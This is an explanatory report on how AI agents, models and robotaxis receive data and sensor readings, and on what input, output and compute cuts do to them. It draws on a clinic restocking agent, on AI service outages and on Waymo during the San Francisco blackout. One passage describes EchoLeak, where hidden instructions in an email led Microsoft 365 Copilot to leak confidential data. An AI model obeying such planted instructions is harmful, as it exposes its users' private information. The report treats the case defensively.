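# How AI systems get their data and sensor readings, and what happens when they are cut off

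## What is an input to an AI system, and what does disconnection mean?

An AI system is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions, or commands to other machines. Most current systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function that developers have fitted to data. An input can be a typed question, a photograph, a row from a database or a reading from a thermometer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, describes input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. The same list has a separate entry for training data, which developers use beforehand to fit the model. The OECD's *What is AI?* uses "input" for both stages and adds that it comes from machines as well as people. In the narrower sense, an input channel is any route by which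 information reaches a running system.

The channels that bring information to an AI system usually belong to someone else. One firm runs the search engine, another runs the weather service, and a hospital runs its own patient database. Any of these can break, and any owner can shut one off on purpose. The effect depends on what the system was getting through the channel and what it already had, so we need to know which of its abilities depend on fresh information and how long it can manage without it. This matters to a pharmacist whose ordering software has gone offline, and to anyone who hopes that disconnecting a dangerous AI would stop it.

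### Weights and the training cutoff

A model's weights store what it learned in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody enters the facts by hand, and the ability to recite them emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic.

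After that, the weights mostly stay the same. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the vast majority of providers don't change a version's weights once they have released it, so a model learns nothing lasting from a conversation. Some AI systems do keep learning in use, but the large language models behind chatbots mostly don't. Disconnection doesn't change the weights either, because they are stored in a file on a disk.

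A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, and its weights hold nothing about later events. Even a new model is therefore out of date at release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's cutoff as June 2026. The gap is much longer for some other models. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, uses cutoffs of June 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, March 2025 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and July 2024 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Where a developer had published no cutoff, *ORQA* inferred a cautious one from the model's release.

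These cutoff dates are less exact than they look. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's model table lists a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Both can be right. People keep writing about a month long after it ends, so the data probably contains relatively little about the last few months it covers, and a developer may prefer to quote the date up to which the model is reliable.

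Asking a model when its training data ends doesn't settle the matter either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's cutoff date, the model's answer, and a date the benchmark measures. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model's answer was April 2024. The benchmark found two break points, in early 2023 and December 2024, and the second is close to the developer's date. The only firm limit is the release date, since no training data can come from after it.

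A model's output also implies a current year, which shows in the verb tenses the model uses for different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that this year matches the end of the training data. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the implied year was 2022 or earlier during the first stage of training and 2023 or later after the second stage, which used a different mix of data.

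### The context

Any information a model has about the present must come through its context, which is all the material available to it when it produces its next output. Even today's date must come this way, because the model has no built-in clock. The context includes the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions, attached documents and images, and results returned by outside software. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The largest Claude contexts hold a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

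When a context fills up, the software around the model can ask it for a summary and continue from that, which may lose details. Some systems also write notes to a file and load them at the start of the next session. None of this needs a live connection to the original source. A system that loses its input channels still has its context, including the last price it fetched and the last temperature it received. Nothing in the context marks these entries as old unless somebody attached a time to them.

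### An agent that restocks a clinic

Unlike a model that only answers questions, which can rely on its user for information, an agent collects information itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over several steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent more briefly as a language model using tools in a loop.

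Imagine a small clinic where such an agent handles the restocking. The agent can query the stock database, open suppliers' websites, and read and send email. It also receives readings from a temperature sensor in the fridge where the clinic keeps its vaccines and insulin.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the clinic's agent could work in the same way. An ordinary program, sometimes called the harness, builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the nurse's question about whether the clinic needs more insulin. It sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for outside software to do something, in this case to look up insulin in the stock database. The program runs the query, appends the result, twelve vials, to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model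 again. This time the model might request a tool to open a supplier's price page, and on the next pass a tool to email an order. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the nurse and requests no more tools.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the same cycle into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They add that using these labels doesn't require assuming that an agent has a human-like mind, only that it helps to know at which step the agent went wrong.

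The program accesses the database and passes the result to the model, which never accesses the database itself, so the program and the model can be on different continents. The program also resends the whole history with every request, because Codex doesn't rely on the server to store the conversation between requests. A break in the connection between the program and the model therefore needn't destroy the record of what the agent was doing.

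### Three cuts

"Unplugging" can mean that the system stops receiving information (an input cut), that it stops being able to act (an output cut), or that it stops running (a compute cut).

Suppose every incoming channel at the clinic fails and everything else keeps working. The agent stops receiving stock counts, suppliers' prices, the nurse's replies and fridge temperatures. It still has the general knowledge of medicines in its weights, and its context still lists twelve vials of insulin. It can still send an order, but the order might go to a supplier who closed yesterday, or be for insulin that a colleague has already bought. If the fridge warms up overnight, the agent won't receive the temperature reading it needs to raise an alarm.

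When an agent's outputs are cut, it still receives readings as the stock runs down, but it can't place an order or warn the nurse. Engineers often impose a partial output cut as a precaution. One example is sandboxing, which the glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for example by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files.

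Limiting internet access cuts the agent's inputs as well as its outputs, because most of its inputs are replies to requests it has sent. With all outgoing traffic blocked, the clinic's agent would receive only what other machines send unasked, such as readings from a fridge sensor that reports every few minutes. Someone who wants the agent to read data but not act has to set permissions for each tool separately, for example by allowing it to read the stock table but not to write to it or send mail.

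A compute cut stops the model. The database and sensors still work, and orders already sent are still on their way, but nothing reads the new data or acts on it. A model's provider can cause this without touching anything on the customer's premises. Anthropic at one point suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later notice that access to Fable 5 was back. In between, a business whose agent ran on Fable 5 could have had working sensors and databases but no model to send the data to. The EU AI Act's term for a deliberate cut is "recall", which includes any measure that aims to disable the use of a system deployers already have.

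### Where the cable runs

Unplugging one cable can cause one or more of these cuts, depending on where the parts of the system are. If the clinic's agent has its program on a computer in the back office and its model in a distant data centre, a single internet line carries the stock figures to the model, carries the model's requests back, and gives the clinic its only access to the computing. If that line fails, the clinic loses all three at once, though the model keeps running for other customers. This arrangement is common; Codex's program, for example, runs on the user's own machine and contacts the model over the web at an address the user can change. If only the provider has failed, the user can point the program at another compatible model.

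The program can also run in a data centre, next to the model. If the manager then pulls the clinic's cable, hoping to switch the agent off, the agent loses access to the stock database and the fridge sensor. It can go on ordering because it still has the suppliers' websites, its email account and an old stock count.

At the other extreme, the whole system runs on one machine. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware, which can be a laptop if the model is small enough. Some robots carry a model that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs motor commands. For these machines, the network is one channel among several, and cutting off compute means switching off the machine's own power.

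| Where the program and model run | What is left after someone pulls the cable on site |
| --- | --- |
| Program at the clinic, model in a data centre | The program and its record of the conversation. No model, so no decisions and no new actions |
| Both in a data centre | The model, supplier websites, email and the ability to order. No stock database, no fridge sensor |
| Both on a laptop at the clinic | The model, files on the laptop, and a fridge sensor if it is wired to the laptop. No websites, no email |
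| Both inside a robot | The model, the robot's own cameras and its motors. No messages from people at a distance |

A robot whose model runs in a data centre belongs in the first row, whatever sensors it has on board, unless it has a simpler controller to fall back on.

### Missing inputs and false ones

Cutting a channel deprives the system of information, but a channel that stays open can also deliver false information, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy. Ezell and colleagues distinguish the two in their list of what goes wrong around agents. Tools can be unavailable, or information can be out of reach, for instance behind a paywall. Information that does arrive can be misleading, or an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

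In the paper's example of a lost input, a customer-support agent looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. The order system limits how often the agent may query it. When the agent hits the limit, it sometimes gives generic advice instead, and the customer has no obvious way to tell that anything was missing.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of corrupted input. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant's model to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. No input was missing, and the email arrived exactly as the attacker had sent it. Cutting off the assistant's email would have helped, because the hidden instructions could not have reached it. Similarly, if the clinic's manager closes the agent's inbox, the agent will receive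 neither forged invoices nor real ones.

In practice, loss and corruption can overlap, depending on how the loss shows up. A signalled loss comes with an error message. The program requests the fridge temperature, gets back a notice that the sensor is offline, and puts that notice in the context, where the model can take account of it. An unsignalled loss looks like a normal reply. Suppose the sensor's battery dies and the hub that relays its readings keeps repeating the last one. Every time the agent requests the temperature, it gets 4 °C in the usual format, though the vaccines could by then be at 15 °C. The sensor has stopped reporting, which is a loss, but the context receives a false number, as it would with corruption.

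## How does a software agent get its information?

The clinic's agent gets all its information about the present, including the stale 4 °C reading, from programs that obtain data and put it in the model's context. We can find where this can fail by following one request from the model to a supplier's server and back.

### One tool call, link by link

Suppose the nurse wants to know what a box of insulin costs today. The program sends the model her question and the list of tools, and the model outputs a tool call, which contains a tool's name and inputs. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, for example, a user wants to know the weather in Paris, and the model outputs a call to get_weather with Paris as the location. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives a tool's specification and later its result, but never its code.

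Whoever configures the program can remove a tool from the model's list, or leave it there and temporarily forbid the model to call it.

The program now runs the tool's code, which has to contact the supplier's server. The code has the server's name but needs its numerical address, so it looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The supplier, or a company it pays, maintains the entry. If the entry disappears, nobody can reach the server, even though it is working. Akamai, a company that delivers web traffic, describes such a case at Amazon Web Services in October 2025. A timing fault between two redundant components led an automatic process to delete the entry for a database service, DynamoDB, in one region. Other Amazon systems that used the database to track their own state also stalled.

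Once the request has an address, it leaves through the clinic's internet provider and crosses other companies' networks. The clinic can block it at its own firewall, and any network operator along the way can drop it.

The supplier's server checks a key, a long secret string that identifies the customer. It looks up whether the key is still valid, what its holder may read, and how many requests the holder has sent. If the key passes these checks, the server looks up the price and returns it. The supplier can cancel the key at any time, and so can the clinic if it suspects theft.

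The program then adds the reply to the context and calls the model again. The developer decides the reply's form, which can be a table of data, plain text or an error code. Even when a reply reaches the program intact, information can still go missing, because the program may shorten a long reply or leave out an error message. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its program doesn't pass on all the error messages.

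Some tools, such as web search, page fetching and code execution for Claude, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the customer's program only has to switch them on. One request from the clinic can set off several searches before an answer comes back, up to a limit on the number of rounds. The traffic to those websites doesn't pass through the clinic's firewall, so a manager who wants to block a website for the agent has to use the tool's settings instead of the clinic's network. In OpenAI's equivalent, these settings include a list of up to 100 permitted domains. According to Anthropic, though, the vast majority of tool calls go to tools that customers have written and run themselves.

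### Messages, memory and documents

The most direct channel is the user. The nurse types a message or attaches a file, and the program puts the text or image in the context. If she's sitting at the machine that runs the program, no outside company is involved. Going through the user is also the usual workaround when another channel breaks, since anyone who can open a web page can paste its text into the conversation.

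Stored memory consists of notes from earlier sessions. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model outputs a request to read or write a note and the customer's program carries it out, so the notes can be stored on a disk in the clinic. They survive any network failure, but they don't reflect anything that changed after the model wrote them.

Retrieval gives a model access to far more documents than its context could hold. Beforehand, a program splits the documents into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Its developers have trained it so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question comes in, the program turns that into a vector too, and compares it with every passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

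similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they're at right angles. The program puts the few highest-scoring passages in the context.

The index is a copy, and somebody has to update it. If the clinic's storage guidelines change in May and nobody has rebuilt the index since April, the agent gets the old guidelines. Deleting a document from the index doesn't necessarily produce an error either. Another passage will then have the highest score, and the model gets that one unless the developer has set a minimum score.

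*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a case in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an employee who wasn't an engineer had built an agent that came to handle sensitive work. When someone wondered how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, nobody knew. Levy and Berger propose checking regularly that the sources are reachable, sample queries return current material, tools return the expected fields, the output has the right structure, and a named person is responsible. Their prototype checker gave the expected verdict in all six test scenarios, but they had written the scenarios themselves, so we don't know how many real failures it would catch. In one scenario, the checker had no way to establish how fresh a source was, and it correctly returned "unknown".

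### Web search and stored pages

When an agent searches the web, the results may come from the live web or from a stored copy of it. OpenAI's *Web search* offers developers three modes: live, cached and disabled. In cached mode, the tool searches saved pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI recommends this mode for stable topics and advises against it when a user needs the latest information or a particular page, which may not have been saved. OpenAI also calls this "offline" search, but it wouldn't help a clinic that had lost its internet connection, because the clinic would need that connection to reach OpenAI's saved pages.

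Opening a specific page doesn't guarantee a current version either. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, the tool keeps copies of pages to avoid repeated requests and may return one that is out of date. Each result includes a retrieval time, but this doesn't show when the page was last changed.

Classmethod's blog post *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a possible example of a tool returning outdated information. A developer asked ChatGPT and Claude about a size limit in the messaging service Slack. ChatGPT answered 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which matched Slack's documentation. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, with a link to the correct page. Repeating the question and switching to other Claude models didn't help. The developer concluded that the tool had probably returned an old copy of the page.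 This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible and would explain why Claude linked to the right page but gave the wrong figures.

An agent may also answer without using a tool that is available to it. According to Anthropic, Claude fetches a page when a user wants a summary of a particular article, but answers a general question about good software design directly. The direct answer comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't draw on anything published after the model was trained. For security reasons, the fetch tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or a search result. If search fails, the model may therefore be unable to open pages that are still online.

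### Accounts, connectors and screens

Much of what an agent needs, such as a user's email or calendar, is behind a login. The user signs in once and approves the connection, and the service issues a token, a temporary key that gives access only to what the user approved. The program sends the token with each request and replaces it when it expires. The user, an employer's administrator or the service itself can cancel the token.

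These renewals sometimes go wrong. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found that authentication failures were strongly associated with code that mishandled expiring credentials. In such a case, the agent can't read the mailbox even though the network and the service are working and the user still wants the connection.

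The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and other large developers, including OpenAI and Google, adopted it in 2025. Connecting ten applications to twenty services could require 200 connectors, one for each pair, but a common format reduces this to 30 adapters, one for each application and each service.

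Under the protocol, a small program called a server sits in front of a data source. When the AI application connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each, and the application passes the list to the model. Tool calls then proceed as before. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* points developers to a ready-made connector for such servers. An MCP server can run on the same machine as the application or on a remote computer. Without a network, a local server can still read local files but can't pass requests to an online service.

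When software has no interface for other programs, an agent can use the screen. The program running the agent takes a screenshot, the model outputs an instruction such as a click at certain coordinates, and the program carries it out and takes another screenshot. Anthropic's desktop and browser tools work this way, with the customer's program doing the clicking. During a network failure the screenshots continue, but they may still show a web page and a price from an hour ago.

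A person can start an agent, or a trigger can start it automatically, either at a set time or when something happens, such as an email arriving. If the trigger fails, the agent doesn't run, so it has no context in which an error message could appear. A person has to notice that, say, the morning's stock report never came, or another program has to check when the agent last ran.

Agents can also receive messages from other agents. If a supplier's agent reports that insulin is in stock, the message enters the context of the clinic's agent as text. The report is no more current than the data the supplier's agent had, and the clinic's agent may have no way to find out how old that data was.

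The table shows what remains if the clinic's internet line fails and both the program and the model run on a computer in the clinic. If the model ran remotely, the agent would stop altogether.

| Channel | After the internet line fails |
| --- | --- |
| User's messages and files | Available from people and disks in the building |
| Stored memory | Available if the notes are on a local disk |
| Retrieval | Available if the index and the model that makes the vectors are both local. Updates from outside stop |
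| Web search | Lost, including searches of a provider's saved pages |
| Connected accounts | Lost, apart from messages already downloaded |
| MCP servers | Local servers with local data still work |
| Screenshots | Available, but web pages on the screen are frozen |
| Triggers | Clocks and changes to local files still work. Incoming email doesn't |
| Other agents | Only those on the same machine or the clinic's own network |

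### Refusal

A data owner can block access even when every machine along the route works normally. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's web fetch guide lists eight error codes, including separate ones for an address forbidden by the settings or the model's restrictions, a page the tool couldn't retrieve, and too many requests. These errors arrive inside a reply that has the web's standard status for success, so a program that checks only that status would record a refused page as a successful fetch.

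Usage limits are the mildest form of refusal because they reset at the end of the hour or month. After a key is cancelled, the agent is refused until someone issues a new one. Both problems affect only one customer, so the clinic can't rely on news of an outage to explain why its agent has stopped getting prices.

Websites can also refuse AI systems in general. The traditional method is a file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) that should stay away. The file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. A block on the server is harder to get around. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for each visit and refuse those that don't pay.

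The effect on an agent depends on which program the site blocks. If the site blocks the crawler that builds a search index, an increasingly outdated copy of the page may stay in the index for a while and then drop out. If it blocks the tool that fetches pages for a user, the agent loses access to the page immediately. In both cases, the nurse can still open the page in her own browser.

An agent that works through a browser with a user's login is harder for a site to distinguish from the user. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for a customer who has signed in. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer needs only the customer's permission, while Amazon argued that the agent must identify itself and that the store may refuse it. If a court sides with the store in a case like this, its order can cut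 off the agent's access to the site even though the user and the agent's developer both want it to continue.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A tool call works only if every link works, so the failures add up. Take five services in series, for example the internet line, the name lookup, the model, the supplier's login system and its database. Suppose that each works 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that all five are working at a given moment is

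0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

or 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% comes to about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, although no single service is down for more than 43 minutes.

Real services can have availability below 99.9%. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's reported availability of around 99.05% for the Claude API, the interface that customers' programs use, over the 90 days to late April 2026. That's roughly 20 hours of disruption. With that figure for the model and 99.9% for the other four, the chain works 98.65% of the time and is down for nearly 10 hours a month.

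Even these figures overstate reliability, because a service counts as working whenever it responds. Shah and colleagues traced 28.0% of the faults they studied to data in a form that the receiving code didn't expect, and 21.9% to changes in other software that the agent's code relied on. These are shares of the bugs that developers reported and fixed, mostly in frameworks for building agents, so they don't measure how often a working agent fails. They do show that a supplier's server can run all month and still be useless to the clinic if someone renames the price field.

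The usual remedy is a second route. If two complete routes each work 99.5% of the time, and either one is enough, the clinic loses access only when both fail at once. The availability is then

1 − 0.005² = 0.999975

or 99.9975%, which leaves about one minute of loss a month. This calculation multiplies the two failure rates, and that's only valid if the routes share no cause of failure. Suppose that both use the clinic's single internet line, which works 99.9% of the time, and have nothing else in common. The combined figure falls to about 99.9%, and the loss rises from one minute a month to 44. Nearly all of it comes from the shared line.

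A backup depends on failing independently of what it backs up, but shared causes of failure do much less damage within a single chain and can even help. If the five services always failed at the same moments, the chain would be down for 43 minutes a month instead of 3.6 hours.

A dependency shared by redundant systems is easy to miss. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Downdetector and the real cost of no upstream dependencies* describes Downdetector, a website where people report outages. Its owner, Ookla, runs it on several cloud providers so that it can detect a failure at any of them. But the site relies on Cloudflare alone for name lookup, content delivery and bot protection, so a Cloudflare failure can take it offline even when every cloud provider is working.

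### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Ookla found that individual AI services became less dependable. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the company analysed 3.72 million reports that US users sent to Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It counted a day as a major disruption when a service drew more than ten times its normal number of reports. Leading AI platforms had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

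Disruption days are based on complaints, and each may contain only a short outage. Claude's 39 days fell mostly within a period for which Anthropic reported about 20 hours of disruption, or about half an hour per day counted. Services are also hard to compare this way, because one that gets few reports on a normal day reaches ten times that number more easily. Nor can we tell from the totals whether the services fail independently. If Claude's 39 days and ChatGPT's two had fallen at random within the 90-day quarter, we'd expect the two services to share about one bad day, but we'd need the dates to know how many they actually shared.

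A better test came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Anthropic first reported errors at 6:23 am Pacific time and fixed them at 9:16, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok was out for three hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's trouble began at about 7:43 and that the company put a fix in place at about 8:17. All three were therefore failing together for at least 34 minutes.

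The overlap alone doesn't prove that the outages had a shared cause. If each service were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. That morning's 34-minute overlap would equal more than 60 years of expected overlap. But the outages were partial, affecting some users and some models, and partial outages are more common. If each service has one 3% of the time, the expected overlap rises to 14 minutes a year, and a 34-minute overlap could plausibly be chance.

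Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its affected "compute partners". Anthropic is a compute partner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic attributed its own outage to an infrastructure issue, without saying where. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, so the Memphis outage is the most likely explanation for both, but neither company has confirmed that it caused Claude's failure.

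ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to the other two. It began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. Some users on X suggested that people had switched to ChatGPT when the other two failed and had overloaded it. That's possible, and it would mean one failure had caused another without any shared equipment, but nobody has published evidence for it. The obvious common suppliers don't seem to have caused the failures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

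A business that kept Grok as a backup for Claude had separate suppliers, contracts and keys, but it may still have reached both through the same route. Notebookcheck (2026) concluded afterwards that two subscriptions help only if they "stand on different legs".

Most customers still had their data that morning but couldn't reliably reach the model, so for them the outage was a compute cut rather than an input cut. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, which its developer blamed on Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Both kinds of cut can happen at once. OpenAI's incident affected 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login and search. A user who can't log in has lost the model, while a user who can log in but not search has the model without web access. Both might send the same complaint to Downdetector, so Ookla's totals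 don't separate them.

Notebookcheck suggests that customers run a model on their own hardware when a provider is unreachable. Such models are weaker than the large cloud models, but Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, runs on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With a local model, the clinic's agent could have read the stock table and the fridge sensor throughout the morning of 3 September. It could also have ordered insulin, because the clinic's internet line was working.

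## How do vehicles, drones and robots sense the world?

The clinic's agent has one sensor of its own, a thermometer in a fridge, and gets the rest of its information from other people's computers. A self-driving car gets most of its information from the dozens of sensors it carries. Its onboard computer runs the driving software without a network, so the car can still detect the road if it loses its connection. But a few of its inputs come from outside, and one of them ran short in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

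### What a robotaxi carries

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo (2024) says its newest set of sensors has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres in every direction. Its older Jaguar cars have 29 cameras. The newer cars need fewer because each camera has a 17-megapixel sensor, according to Waymo (2026).

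Of these sensors, only cameras can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. They depend on light from elsewhere, so darkness, glare and dirt all degrade the image, and software has to infer distance from the image. A lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times the echoes. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, which puts the object 30 metres away. Millions of such echoes make a three-dimensional picture of the street. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which get through rain, fog and snow better, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the ambulance is in view.

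Other sensors measure the machine's own motion. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and wheel counters measure how far the wheels have turned. A wheel with a circumference of two metres that has turned 500 times has covered a kilometre, if it hasn't slipped. Together, these sensors track the car's movement since its last known position, with an error that grows as the car travels. Waymo fits its cars with two inertial systems, and each can take over if the other develops a fault.

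### Combining imperfect readings

Sensor fusion is the combining of several imperfect readings into one estimate. In the simplest case, two sensors measure the same distance and get *x*₁ and *x*₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives each reading a weight of one over its squared error:

*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The typical error of the result is

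σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is always smaller than either error alone.

Suppose a radar measures the distance to a parked van as 20 metres, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and a camera measures it as 21 metres, with a typical error of 0.6 metres. The radar's reading gets four times the weight of the camera's, so the combined estimate is 20.2 metres, with a typical error of 0.27 metres. The error rises to only 0.3 metres if the camera fails and to 0.6 metres if the radar fails, which is still accurate enough to brake for a van.

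Suppose instead that a fault makes the radar report 40 metres, and the software still treats the reading as accurate to within 0.3 metres. The combined estimate becomes 36.2 metres. The camera alone would have given a much better estimate. Fusion tolerates a missing sensor well, but a false reading badly distorts the result unless something makes the software stop relying on it.

Modern cars use neural networks for this instead of a two-line formula, but tests show the same pattern. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a network that detects objects from cameras and lidar. During training, its developers randomly withheld sensors with a probability of 15% so that the network would learn to work without them. It kept 87.9% of its score on a standard detection measure with every camera off, and 79.7% with the lidar off. It kept only 67.3% of its average precision, a second measure, without lidar.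 The paper concludes that the system preserves essential safety margins. That claim is too strong, because a detection score doesn't show whether the missed objects were parked cars or children.

*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a network that skips the fusion step when the camera or lidar data is missing and passes on the other sensor's data.

Corrupted data is harder to handle. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can cut the accuracy of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points, and that fusing data from a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one good sensor alone. It proposes estimating each sensor's current reliability and giving doubtful images less weight. When sensors failed, a system that did this lost 1.2 points, while the comparison system lost about 5. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for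 Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs against eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance, and found that having two sensors doesn't by itself make a system robust.

Spare sensors help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Spray from a lorry can cover several cameras at once, so Waymo fits its cameras with cleaning systems and relies on lidar and radar when the cameras can't see well. It also has independent power sources for the critical driving systems.

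### What comes from outside

A car's satellite positioning receiver is on board, but it depends on signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, which tunnels and tall buildings block. Waymo therefore doesn't rely on GPS alone. It maps an area in advance, down to kerbs and lane markings, and the car finds its position by matching its sensor readings against the stored map. Waymo (2021) said that its cars don't need a mobile signal to operate, even in San Francisco's Broadway Tunnel.

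A car's map is a stored copy, so roadworks can make it wrong overnight. The car receives new maps and software over the network, but it can usually finish a trip without them. The city also supplies information through traffic lights, which the car's cameras read without a network.

The remaining outside input is human advice. When the driving software can't determine what to do, the car sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At most of these companies, the agent only advises, and the vehicle's software decides whether to follow the advice. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

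Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay on the link is 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 to those abroad. Agents take seconds on average to answer, and according to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The number of requests is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

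An agent's advice can also be wrong. The same Senate report cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The software can reject bad advice, but that didn't keep the car from passing the bus.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

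Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also sends an agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out from noon that day, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

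Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both mistakenly counted stops as cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

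Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. We can't get a failure rate by comparing this with the 1,593 stops, because a car that waited three minutes and then crossed could be in both counts.

A few badly placed cars caused most of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and seven of the incidents blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

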